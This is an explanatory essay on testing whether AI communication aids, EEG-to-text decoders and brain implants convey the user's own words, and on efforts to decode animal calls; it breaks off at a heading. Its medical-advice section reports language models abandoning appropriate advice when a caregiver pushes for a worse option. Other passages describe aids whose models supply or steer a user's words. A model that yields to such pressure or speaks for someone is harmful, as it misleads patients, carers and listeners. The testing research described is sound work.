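A message-passing test demands effort from a person who may be tired, anxious or unwell, but examiners can do much of the testing on the software alone. They can record everything that goes into an AI system, change one item, run the system again and compare the words that come out, which they can't do with a human helper.

Suppose the woman in the care home uses a device that turns her eye movements into sentences using a language model. A support worker set it up and typed in a few lines about her. The examiners can replace her recorded eye movements with random ones or another resident's, or have a different worker set up the device. If the words are hers, they should change when the eye movements change, but not when only the worker changes.

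| What the examiners change | If the words come from her | If they come from the worker | If they come from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data replaces her eye movements | Words become wrong or stop | No change | No change |
| A different worker sets up the device | No change | Words change | No change |
| Another resident's eye movements replace hers | Words change | No change | No change |

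Most language models pick words partly at random, so the same inputs can produce different sentences. The examiners should first run the device many times with nothing changed, to learn how much its output varies. They also have to keep the question the same, because the answer should change if the new worker asks about lunch instead of the move.

The noise test, which replaces the signal with random data, shows whether the output depends on the signal, but not who produced the signal. If a helper were holding the woman's hand over a keyboard, replacing the typed letters with random ones would ruin the message even if the helper had chosen every key. Assisted typing therefore needs a message-passing test, and the noise test suits devices that take a signal directly from the person.

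### Reading sentences from the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, so a system that turned EEG into sentences could help many people who can neither speak nor move. Several research groups had reported encouraging scores for such systems. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked whether those scores depended on brain activity.

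The team used public EEG recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. In the main system they examined, one network processes the EEG for each word and passes the result to BART, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained one copy of the system on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each copy on both.

They also tested with and without teacher forcing, which is easiest to explain with an example. Say the correct sentence is "I want to stay here", and the model has begun with "I hope". In ordinary use it must carry on from its own mistake. With teacher forcing, the examiners discard "hope", give the model "I want" and ask only for the next word. Then they give it "I want to" and ask for the next, and so on to the end. At each step *k* the model works with

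P(*w*ₖ | correct *w*₁ … *w*ₖ₋₁, *x*, *s*),

where *s* is the EEG and *x* is any other text it has. The correct earlier words reveal a lot about the next one, so the model can score well even if *s* is useless. Developers use teacher forcing in training because it speeds up learning, and it does no harm there. In a test it is misleading, because nobody has the correct sentence when a paralysed person is trying to say something new.

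The scores below are BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence, with a penalty for output that is too short.

| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores. The EEG added nothing to them, since the system that had never received a brain signal scored very slightly higher than the one that had.

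The output sentences show the same thing. One participant had read that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous. With teacher forcing, the system produced an identical jumble from EEG and from noise, with "good", "but" and "one" in the right places. Without it, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise version produced a sentence about a man with a degree from the University of Virginia. Both sentences are fluent and read like the Wikipedia biographies such a system would imitate if it had no other information.

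Jo and colleagues also tried two other language models. Without teacher forcing, one of them, T5, scored slightly higher on EEG than a copy that had only ever received noise (16.64 against 15.54). With a second set of recordings, the gap was half a point. These differences may reflect some information in the signal or may be chance, but they are too small to make conversation possible.

A system trained on EEG may do much worse on noise either because it was decoding the EEG or because the input was unfamiliar. The copy trained on noise is therefore important because it shows what score is possible with no signal, which a real decoder has to beat. Another useful check, harder to pass, is to feed the system real EEG recorded while the person read a different sentence. The output should then match that sentence.

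### Where EEG stands in 2026

*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, July 2026) repeated the comparison with eight models. On the older recordings, real EEG again scored no better than noise. The team attributed much of this to the recordings themselves. EEG drifts with attention, tiredness and the exact position of the electrodes, and nobody in the older recordings reread the same sentences on another day. A model therefore had no way to learn which parts of the signal came from the sentence and which came from the reader's state or the electrode placement that day.

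So the team made new recordings. Seven volunteers did five days of meditation training, and the team kept the two who scored best on a test of attention. Over eight days, these two read everyday Chinese sentences word by word and then repeated them in their heads. They went through one set of sentences 4 times and another set 16 times.

Zhang and colleagues also changed what they measured. A language model can represent a sentence as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. They trained each system to turn EEG into such a list and measured how closely it correlated with the list for the correct sentence. The best system's correlation was 17.1% with EEG and 6.5% with noise, and all eight systems did clearly better with EEG. This is good evidence that the recordings contain a pattern that recurs with a particular sentence.

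This is still far from writing the sentence down. When the researchers scored written output from the new recordings, the BART system got 14.36 on EEG and 14.18 on noise, nearly the same score for both, as before. The correlations come from only two people, who were picked for their concentration. The team also found that extra training sentences helped only if they came from the set used in the test, so the systems may be recognising familiar sentences more than reading new ones.

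Their measurements of the raw signals show why the task is so hard. When one person imagined the same sentence on different days, the recordings had an average similarity of 18.3%, compared with 17.7% when the sentences were different. Between different people, the similarity was between 14% and 15%, whether or not the sentence was the same. An EEG recording therefore carries a fair amount of information about the person but very little about the sentence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that performance close to machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence, 40 times what they had. They got that figure by extending a straight line far beyond their data, and they acknowledge that it ignores diminishing returns.

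Anyone offered a headset that writes free sentences from EEG should ask how its scores without teacher forcing compare with those of a copy trained on noise. The evidence so far suggests that the sentences would mostly come from the language model.

### Implants whose users can reject a sentence

Electrodes inside the brain pick up the firing of individual nerve cells and give far better results. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, a network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns those sounds into the most likely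 words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, mostly without researchers present, while keeping a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences in that time, averaging 56 words a minute.

The researchers checked accuracy by showing him sentences on a screen and asking him to say them. The system got more than 99% of the words right when he voiced them at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed them silently at about 50 words a minute. A language model without his brain signals would almost never guess the sentence on the screen, so this test serves the same purpose as a noise test, provided the software does not receive the on-screen text.

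In daily life only he knew what he had meant. After each sentence he could correct the words and rate them, and the researchers told him to be strict, so that "cat" for "cats" counted as a mistake. He rated 53.3% of the sentences correct as they first appeared, corrected another 12.9% and left 26.1% as mostly correct, and the remaining 7.7% were wrong. He made his ratings and corrections by eye gaze or with a cursor, so they did not depend on the speech decoder he was judging. A person who can communicate only through EEG has no separate way to object.

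The "mostly correct" sentences deserve some caution. One read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The language model makes wrong sentences grammatical, so they don't look like errors to anyone else. He could have fixed them but often decided it wasn't worth the trouble, as people do in conversation. A colleague who heard the sentence about whales would probably ask what he meant. But a doctor or lawyer who later relied on a log of what he had said would need his ratings along with the text.

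By 2025 implants could also produce speech directly. The review *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* reports that they can synthesise a voice instantly and preserve tone, speed and volume. Users can no longer check a sentence before others hear it, but ordinary speakers can't do this either, and users can still correct a mistake aloud when they hear it.

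All this evidence concerns people who knew a language well before they lost the ability to speak it, and who can read and judge the output. The man's corrections are a large part of the reason for trusting the system, so the results don't carry over to someone whose understanding of language is uncertain.

### Language models in communication aids

Most people who use communication aids have no implant and communicate much more slowly. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) cites rates of 125 to 185 words a minute for spoken conversation and about 12 to 18 for users of aids. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) mentions rates as low as 2. At that speed a ten-word sentence takes five minutes, and the conversation has usually moved on by the time it is finished.

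Language models can suggest whole sentences at once, and many users like the idea. In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), the 12 users who tried live suggestions believed these could save time and effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. *Why So Serious?* looked at jokes, which depend on timing. Five users tested four AI interfaces and were willing to give up some control over the wording if it meant making the joke in time. Earlier research had found users more reluctant to give up that control.

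Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who trained a model on his own messages, averaged 41.7 words a minute when he accepted its suggestions and 31.4 without them. He and his colleagues call the improvement marginal because his speed varied so much from message to message. He also noticed the model "subtly steering dialogue in specific directions", towards topics and phrases he had used before. The model received only the words he had typed in the current message, so the steering came from the past messages it was trained on.

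Other aids take in much more. Frisch and colleagues describe systems that might use the conversation, camera images, the speaker's identity or hints from the other person. These inputs are all part of the context, *x*. They improve the model's guesses about what a person in this situation would say, but they also make the source of the words harder to identify, because the model can guess correctly without any input from the user. For example, a device that picks up the question "Tea or coffee?" and has a record that the user always has tea can answer correctly while she is asleep.

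Her acceptance of a suggestion is also weaker evidence than it looks. If she types two words a minute, replacing a ten-word suggestion takes five minutes, while accepting it may take one blink, so she might accept a sentence that is only half right. Frisch and colleagues expect that tired users may accept longer predictions, and suggest that a system could offer more of them as its user tires. That would save effort but give the model the most influence when the user is least able to check it. Their other suggestion, to give the language model less weight when the user starts making a lot of corrections, seems better.

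### The comparison with facilitated communication

Griffiths and colleagues argue that some of these designs resemble facilitated communication, in which helpers turned out to be writing the messages. They use casuistry, a method in ethics that compares a new case with a similar one that people have already judged.

Their first case is the aid that bases its replies only on the other person's speech. In their trial run, the partner talked about the rain and then about a pub crawl with a quiz on Friday. ChatGPT called it a great time and asked whether the pubs had been chosen. The partner could easily have taken that as a yes, though no user had agreed to go. Here the language model has the role of the FC helper. Their second case is the aid that chats from a profile about superheroes and football. There, whoever wrote the profile has the helper's role, and may sincerely believe every line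 of it.

Changing the inputs distinguishes these cases. The first aid would still talk about the quiz if its user left the room, because it receives no input from her. If someone replaced Marvel comics with opera in the second aid's profile, the aid would present the same woman as an opera lover.

Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that every aid with a language model amounts to "techno-FC". They distinguish a user who understands a message and chooses it from one who does not understand what the device is producing. An AI aid is also easier to examine than FC. A human helper's influence was unconscious and left no record, but a developer can store everything that went into the model and run it again. If the company does not keep this record, examiners lose the best evidence about who wrote the message.

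Griffiths and colleagues also worry about children. They describe a speech therapist asking a child about a photograph. The child picks "nervous", then "me", then "Mom", and the therapist builds on each answer. A language model could turn the first word into a fluent sentence at once, and the child might lose practice in working out what she thinks. The worry is reasonable, but they argue for it without testing it. Much would depend on whether the child could correct the aid's sentence or the exchange ended there.

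### When suspicion falls on the user

For *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine adults who use speech devices. One of them, John, had given major speeches, and people had then asked how the machine knew what to say. His greatest fear about AI was that it would either say things he wouldn't or strengthen the belief that users are not expressing their own thoughts. Another, Kadeem, had tried to sort out a problem with his bank and described "agents hanging up on me because they thought I was AI". None of the nine was using AI to write messages.

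Kadeem's experience shows that listeners judge by the sound of the voice, which doesn't show who chose the words. Beneteau and colleagues want devices to label which words a person composed and which a model generated. That would help Kadeem only if the bank believed the label. It could also lead people to discount any sentence that contains a prediction, although predictive text is common on ordinary phones. Weinberg had a related problem when people reading over his shoulder mistook suggestions on his screen for his own words before he had accepted them.

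Testing the device is fairer than testing the user. If a manufacturer can show that its aid produces no speech without input and reproduces rare words accurately, all its users benefit and none of them has to be tested. An aid that only reads aloud what its user types letter by letter hardly needs the test.

### Advice that bends towards whoever is typing

An operator can also sway an AI without writing any of its words. This matters most when the AI advocates for a being that can't take part, such as an infant or a dog. The AI may present what the carer hoped to hear as a view of what is good for the patient.

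Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines, a third each about older adults, children and animals. Each case had a recommended course of action and a worse one. They made 13 versions of each case, keeping the facts about the patient the same while changing the caregiver's wishes and manner. One AI played the caregiver and another played the doctor or vet, in conversations of up to five exchanges. Another model then judged whether the advice was still appropriate.

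The team took the cases in which a model had first answered a neutral question with appropriate advice and counted how often it gave inappropriate advice by the fifth exchange.

| Model | Caregiver expressed no preference | Caregiver wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
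| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The caregiver's preference raised the rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The caregiver's manner, such as being distressed or stressing how well they knew the patient, raised it by only 2.0 to 6.9 points when they did not ask for the worse option. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 kept its medical objections to an acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was only spitting up, but offered the drug anyway.

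For 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers had the same request come either from the patient or from the patient's adult child. The request raised the rate of bad advice by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference well within the margin of error. The models responded similarly to both, though one might expect an adviser to weigh the two requests differently, since a patient may take risks with her own health that her child may not take for her. The models also seldom asked what the patient wanted. When the caregiver pushed for the worse option, they asked, or advised finding out, in 12.6% of the replies where they first gave bad advice and in 17.5% of the final replies where the advice had stayed appropriate.

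The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. On a matched set, the caregiver's preference raised the rate of bad advice by 46.7 points in the AI judge's ratings, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points in the trainees' ratings. The true effect could be less than half of what the table shows. The simulated caregivers also kept pressing for the same thing, which real ones may not do. In the children's cases, an instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 56.7% to 42.1%.

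*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how far four models changed their treatment recommendations when told what the patient wanted. The tests, run in March, used one cancer case and one heart case drawn from care workers' notes. Each model received each case 13 times, once with no statement from the patient and 12 times with a different statement at the end, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. This made 104 trials in all. The models rated their own recommendations from 1, the most cautious treatment, to 5, the most aggressive.

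All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. Statements about risk moved the ratings most, and statements about making one's own decisions moved them least. Between 62.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 100% (DeepSeek-R1) of the shifts were in the direction the patient's words implied. With no statement from the patient, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and two other models averaged 2.0. That 1.5-point gap is larger than the average shift the patient's statements produced in any of the four models.

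This pilot used two cases, one run of each trial and ratings that the models gave themselves. A small shift in recommendations is not always a fault, because some treatments are right for nearly any patient. The more useful result is that when a model acknowledged a patient's values, they did not reliably influence its recommendations. When Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it reasoned, its recommendations shifted slightly less than they had without that instruction. A sentence such as "given how much you value your independence" is therefore no evidence that the value affected the advice.

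The two studies used different models and measures, so their results are not directly comparable, but together they suggest a better experiment. Examiners could keep the medical facts fixed, reverse the patient's stated wish in half the trials and the carer's in the other half, and compare how far the advice moves. If it moves 0.3 points for the patient and 1.5 for the carer, the AI is speaking for the carer. Even then, the patient's wish reaches the model as text that somebody typed, and the model cannot check whether the patient expressed it.

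### A protocol for testing a communication aid

The choice of test words matters as much as the number of trials. Suppose a working aid delivers the word the woman intends 90% of the time. If she intends "stay", and the language model would produce "stay" 70% of the time without her, a working aid is only about 1.3 times as likely as a useless one to give the correct word (0.9 ÷ 0.7). If she intends "fox", which the model would produce on its own once in a thousand tries, the ratio is 900. It would take about 27 correct "stays" in a row to provide as much evidence as one correct "fox". Frisch and colleagues recommend having people copy phrases with rare words, and inviting them to write things they think will be difficult for the system.

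The steps below apply when an aid adds content of its own and the person using it may be unable to check that content. The examiners should explain the test to her and get her agreement as far as she can give it. They should also keep the test sentences off the loudspeaker and out of her records.

1. **Log the inputs.** For a week, record her selections, the other person's speech, the profile, the hidden instructions to the model and the model's version.
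2. **Remove her input.** Run the aid with no selections, and then with random ones that match hers in number and timing, at least 20 times each. With no selections it should produce nothing.
3. **Change the operator.** Replay her selections with a blank profile, with one written by a stranger and with one containing a few false facts. If the false facts turn up in her messages, the profile is supplying content.
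4. **Change the user.** Replay another person's selections with her profile. Show a judge 20 pairs of messages, one from each person, and ask which of the two fits her selections. A judge who was guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time.
5. **Hide the answer.** Have her describe pictures that the operator and the software have no access to, choosing objects with uncommon names.
6. **Offer wrong sentences.** Show her 20 pairs of sentences about her day, one true and one false, and let her choose by a route outside the aid, such as a head shake. Again, 15 right is a reasonable pass mark.
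7. **Go through the log with her.** If she can, have her rate how well each message matched what she meant and how much control she had. Count how often she edited a suggestion and how often she let a near miss stand.
8. **Repeat after changes.** A new model or a rewritten profile can alter what the aid says while her selections stay the same.

If she reliably rejects false sentences, it matters less that the aid can chat without her, because she decides which sentences to use. If she accepts whatever appears, listeners should go by her own selections and ignore the sentences the model built around them. She may have said only "home", "no" and "sister", and the people around her can then ask what she meant.

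## Checking translations of animal sounds

Researchers have to work out what a call means from when animals make it and what other animals do when they hear it. They can't offer a whale a true sentence and a false one and watch which it rejects, as examiners can with the woman in the care home.

Headlines about decoding animal language don't distinguish between four achievements: sorting recordings into kinds of call, finding patterns in how animals vary and combine their calls, showing that a call gives other animals information, and translating a call into a sentence. Someone who speaks no Japanese could sort the announcements at a Tokyo railway station by their chimes and notice that one phrase always comes just before the doors close. If she then saw passengers run whenever they heard that phrase, she would know that it gave them information, but not whether it meant "the doors are closing",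 "hurry up" or "last train".

By late 2026 researchers had sorted the calls of many species and found patterns in several. For some species, including elephants, dolphins and zebra finches, they also had good evidence that calls carry information. Nobody had translated any animal's calls into sentences. The nearest thing to an exception is the honeybee's waggle dance, which shows nestmates the direction and distance of food. People can read both from a video.

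### Sorting calls and finding patterns

Earth Species Project, a non-profit research group, built NatureLM-audio to sort recordings. A user gives it a sound and a question in English, such as which species is calling or whether the bird is an adult, and it returns an answer in English. Its developers tested it on recordings with known answers, and it could sometimes identify species that were missing from its training recordings. This helps an ecologist who has months of forest recordings to sort. But its answers describe the animal and don't speak for it. If it prints "a young finch begging", the word "begging" comes from the people who labelled the training recordings.

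Google's DolphinGemma, released in April 2025, was trained on decades of recordings of Atlantic spotted dolphins. It works like a language model but predicts the next piece of dolphin sound instead of the next word. Its input and output are both dolphin sounds, and no stage of the process involves English. Animal Survival International's *We're close to translating animal languages* nevertheless described it as a program "to translate dolphins".

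Project CETI studies sperm whales, which exchange short, patterned bursts of clicks called codas. *Listening to the Deep* (Maier, 2026) reports roughly 22 coda types, and the two most common make up about two-thirds of all recordings. A program that always predicted the most common type would therefore be right at least a third of the time, so a program has to do better than that before anyone can claim it predicts codas.

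In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues at Project CETI analysed 8,719 codas and found more variety than the list of types suggests. They described each coda by one of 18 rhythms and one of five tempos. A whale may also add an extra click, and two whales calling together may gradually stretch or shorten their codas in step. The team counted 143 frequently used combinations of these features, so the whales could in principle send many more than 22 different messages.

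The linguist Gašper Beguš and colleagues studied the frequencies inside the clicks instead of the timing between them. In 2025 they reported two recurring patterns, which they compared to the human vowels "a" and "i". In English, changing the vowel turns "pin" into "pan", but nobody has shown that changing the "vowel" in a coda makes any difference to a whale.

In a 2026 paper, Beguš, Leban and Gero studied a program that had learned to produce realistic codas. As Maier explains, they looked for the features of the sound that the program relied on. Their findings are hypotheses about whales, because a feature that helps a program imitate a coda may mean nothing to a whale that hears it.

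Maier concludes that, after decades of fieldwork, nobody knows what any of these patterns mean. Melodies also have rhythm, tempo and ornament, but nobody can translate a melody into a sentence. The whale research has so far produced a list of well-defined features whose meaning researchers could test.

### Playing a call back

The usual test is a playback experiment, in which researchers play a recorded call when the thing it supposedly refers to is absent.

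African elephants avoid bees. In *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants* (2010), King, Soltis and colleagues played them the buzzing of disturbed bees. The elephants retreated, shook their heads and made a distinctive rumble. The team then played the rumble alone, and the elephants that heard it also retreated and shook their heads. In *African Elephant Alarm Calls Distinguish between Threats from Humans and Bees* (Soltis, King and colleagues, 2014), rumbles that elephants had made on hearing the voices of Samburu tribesmen also caused listeners to flee. But only the bee rumbles made them shake their heads, a movement that may help to prevent stings. The listeners apparently learned from the rumble what kind of danger to expect.

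Translating the rumble into an English sentence adds meaning that the experiment doesn't establish. The rumble could mean "there are bees", "run and shake your head" or "I am frightened in the way that bees frighten me", and all three predict the same behaviour.

### Do elephants have names?

The best-known recent playback experiment tested a more ambitious claim, that elephants address each other with something like names. In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (2024), Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues analyzed 469 rumbles from wild elephants in Kenya, made by 101 callers to 117 receivers. They could tell from the situation whom each rumble was addressed to, for example because only one adult was away from the family group.

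They first tested whether software could identify the receiver from the sound. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of simple decision trees, and tested it on calls that weren't in its training data. It identified the right receiver for 27.5% of the calls. When the team shuffled the acoustic measurements among the calls, so that they carried no information, average accuracy fell to 8.0%. This baseline is well above one in 117 because some elephants received far more of the calls than others.

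The software might have been recognising the caller. If one elephant mostly calls her sister, a program that identifies her voice can predict that a call is for her sister without detecting any name. So Pardo and colleagues compared pairs of calls by the same elephant. Calls to the same receiver were more alike than calls to different receivers, even when those receivers had the same kind of relationship to the caller.

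None of this shows that elephants notice the difference. The playback experiment, with 17 elephants, went as follows.

1. The team made a prediction that could fail. If a rumble is specific to one elephant, she should respond more strongly to it than to a rumble that the same caller directed at somebody else.
2. They matched the recordings. Both came from the same caller, so a preference for a particular relative's voice could not explain a difference. Most recordings served as the test for one elephant and the control for another, which guards against a result that depends on some recordings simply being more exciting.
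3. They hid a loudspeaker under camouflage netting or in a vehicle, about 49 metres from the elephant, and played one recording.
4. They waited at least seven days before playing that elephant the other one, and balanced the order so that the test did not always come first.
5. They compared how soon the elephant approached or called, how often she called, and how soon and for how long she became watchful.

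The elephants approached and called sooner after hearing a recorded rumble meant for them than after a control recording, and they made about 2.4 times as many calls. One elephant called eight times and walked up to the loudspeaker after the rumble meant for her, but called only once and stayed where she was after the control. Only one elephant clearly responded more strongly to the control.

Yossi Yovel, a neuroecologist at Tel Aviv University, told National Geographic that a sound is a name only if more than one caller uses it. If someone says "hi hi hi" to one friend and "hey hey hey" to another, software would identify "Hi" as the first friend's name and "Hey" as the second's. The playback results don't rule out this kind of error, because the first friend might well come running at a recording of "hi hi hi" in a familiar voice.

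Pardo and colleagues looked for names shared between callers, with mixed results. Different callers addressing the same elephant sounded slightly more alike than callers addressing different elephants. But when the software had to identify a receiver from callers whose calls to her were not in its training data, it was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.4% when the measurements were shuffled. The team suggests that the data may have been too sparse, or that elephants share labels only in part. So far there is good evidence that some rumbles are specific to the elephant they address, but only weak evidence that elephants have names in the human sense.

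### Where playback falls short

Seventeen is a small sample, and even that was hard to reach. Pardo told Popular Science's *African elephants use name-like calls to address each other* that the team needed very clear recordings of long-distance calls with a known caller and a known receiver, and that he was "a little shocked" when the result reached statistical significance. Two of the five measures, both of watchfulness, showed no significant difference, and the team did not adjust for the greater chance of a false positive when testing several measures. A simple adjustment multiplies each probability by five, the number of measures. The results for approaching (0.009) and calling (0.005) become 0.045 and 0.025, which are still below the usual 5% threshold, though the first only narrowly.

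Responses can also be ambiguous. When an elephant approached or called, she did so on average 100 seconds after the recording, with wide variation. An elephant who sets off after a minute and a half may be looking for the caller or may just be moving on. A lack of response is even harder to interpret, because she may not have understood the call or may have understood it but had no reason to come.

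Playing sounds to animals can also disturb them. Pardo said in Colorado State University's *Elephants have names for each other like people do, new study shows* that his elephants were probably confused for a while and then got on with their lives. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) lists worse cases, in which male sperm whales broke off feeding dives when they heard killer whales and song sparrows raised about 40% fewer young under constant predator noise. Repeated playback of friendly calls made groups of marmosets friendlier for a time, so an experiment can create the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

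Project CETI may soon face this problem. *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales*, published by Atmos, reports that the project's scientists hope to use WhAM, a program that generates artificial codas, in playback experiments. Artificial codas would let them change one feature at a time, such as the supposed vowel, which is the cleanest way to test whether that feature matters, but they would also be saying something to whales without knowing what it meant.

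### The Coller Dolittle Prize

Yovel chairs the Coller Dolittle Prize, which pays $100,000 a year for progress towards two-way communication with animals. Entrants must use non-invasive methods, work with the animal's own signals in more than one context and show a measurable response from the animal, according to the Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize* (2026).

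Laela Sayigh and colleagues won in 2025 for research on bottlenose dolphins in Florida. Biologists already knew that each dolphin has a signature whistle that identifies it, and that others copy the whistle to address it. Sayigh's team found other whistles that many dolphins share. Playback experiments suggested that one of them works as an alarm and that dolphins use another when they hear something unexpected.

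Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, won in June 2026. She had sorted the calls of zebra finches into 11 types, with meanings such as hunger, aggression and bonding, and wanted to know whether the birds agreed. Her team trained finches to press a button that played calls of different types. Only one type earned seeds each day. The birds quickly learned to wait for the seeds when they heard that type and to cut the other calls short.

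When the finches made mistakes, they confused long-range contact calls with short-range ones, which sound very different, but never short contact calls with short alarm calls, which sound much alike. Elie told Scientific American that the finches "agree with my organization" of the calls.

This is strong evidence that finches group calls by how they use them and not only by sound. In its announcement, the foundation goes further, concluding that a call brings a mental image of its meaning to the bird's mind. But finches could make the same mistakes without mental images if they treat two calls alike because similar events usually follow both. The button test also can't check the English labels. If Elie had swapped the labels "hunger" and "aggression", the finches would have pressed the button in the same way. The labels depend on her observations, over more than 15 years, of what the birds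 were doing when they called.

| Species | Calls sorted into types | Patterns found | Information other animals act on | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale | Yes, about 22 codas | Rhythm, tempo, extra clicks, vowel-like frequencies | No coda has an established meaning | No |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Yes | Whistles that many dolphins share | Identity; probably alarm | No |
| African elephant | Yes | Features specific to the receiver | Bees, people, and who is being addressed | No |
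| Zebra finch | Yes, 11 types | Calls with related uses | Birds group calls by use | No |

The competition also has a grand prize, worth $500,000 in cash or a $10 million investment, for a system that lets an animal communicate independently without recognising that its partner is human. Winning would not require the humans to understand the conversation. When scientists in Alaska played a contact call to a humpback whale named Twain, she answered for about 20 minutes, which shows that people can take turns with an animal without knowing what either side has said.

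### The chimpanzee and his teachers

In the 1970s, several American teams tried to teach apes a human language instead of using the animals' own signals. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, raised a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, and had teachers instruct him in signs from American Sign Language. Over time, they recorded many combinations Nim signed, such as "more eat" and "play me".

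Terrace and his colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of these combinations and at first thought they had found grammar. Nim put certain signs, such as "more", in a consistent position, which neither memorised phrases nor a simple habit of position could explain. Then Terrace watched the videotapes and saw that most of Nim's signs followed a prompt from his teacher, who had often just made one or more of the same signs. Nim also interrupted far more than a child does. The teachers had written down Nim's signs but not their own. In 1979 the team published the analysis in *Science* and withdrew the conclusion that Nim could make sentences.

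Other ape researchers objected that Nim was a poor test because he had dozens of teachers and spent much of his time in drills, which could have taught him to copy. A later study gave this objection some support when it found that he signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation. Allen and Beatrix Gardner, who had taught signs to a chimpanzee called Washoe, had better evidence from a message-passing test. They showed their chimpanzees slides that the person reading the signs could not see, and the chimpanzees named the objects correctly far more often than expected by chance. This supports the claim that apes can learn signs for things, but not the claim that they form sentences.

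Nim's teachers had prompted him in plain sight without realising how much they were contributing, much as the questioners of the horse Clever Hans did not notice their own movements. Terrace's statistical analysis found a real pattern in Nim's signs but did not reveal that the teachers were part of its source. Anyone who finds structure in an exchange between an animal and a machine should therefore keep a record of both sides.

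### Translating without a dictionary

Translation software usually learns from parallel texts, which are documents available in both languages, but none exist for whales. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked whether a translator could learn without such texts.

Their idea resembles solving a coded puzzle. An English reader has three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The reader knows that sharks eat sharks and salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat tiny shrimp-like animals called mysids. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" is probably "shark". If so, "eog" is "salmon" and "bennog" is "herring".

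A computer can do the same on a large scale. It considers many possible translators, applies each one to all the recordings and keeps the one whose English is most plausible. If *f* is a translator, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the recorded messages and *ρ*(*y*) is the plausibility of an English text *y*, the computer chooses the *f* that gives the highest value of

*ρ*(*f*(*x*₁)) × *ρ*(*f*(*x*₂)) × … × *ρ*(*f*(*x*ₘ)).

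The plausibility scores come from a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has just returned from the reef and mentions seeing many turtles there. If the translator changes "reef" to "ocean basin" in the first sentence only, the two sentences no longer fit together, and GPT-3 rated the pair about 10,000 times less likely. If it makes the change everywhere, it puts turtles in the deep ocean, which is also implausible. They hope that, over enough messages, every seriously wrong translator will produce implausible text like this.

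They proved that this can work in simplified settings. In one of these, each message states a relation between two things, as in the Welsh example. Apart from a constant factor, the error is at most

log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*),

where *n* is the number of things that the English side describes, *r* the number that the animals describe, *d* the average number of facts about each thing, *m* the number of recorded messages and *α* the agreement between the two sides' pictures of the world, from just above 0 to 1. More recordings shrink only the second term. If *α* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the first term becomes four times as large, and only a language with four times as many facts about each thing can make up for it. Rich languages are therefore easier to translate in this way than simple ones, which is encouraging if whales have a lot to say to each other and discouraging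 if they don't.

The proof depends on some large assumptions. The correct translator has to be among the candidates, and no two messages can share a translation. Somebody must already have divided the sounds into something like text. The proof also doesn't account for computing time. Goldwasser and colleagues tested it on small artificial languages they generated.

Another worry is that the method uses a language model's prior to choose between translations. When examiners test a communication aid, they try to rule out that kind of prior as the source of the words. If whales often say things to which a model trained on human writing assigns low probability, the method will choose a sensible English sentence over the correct one.

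### Could a consistent mistranslation survive?

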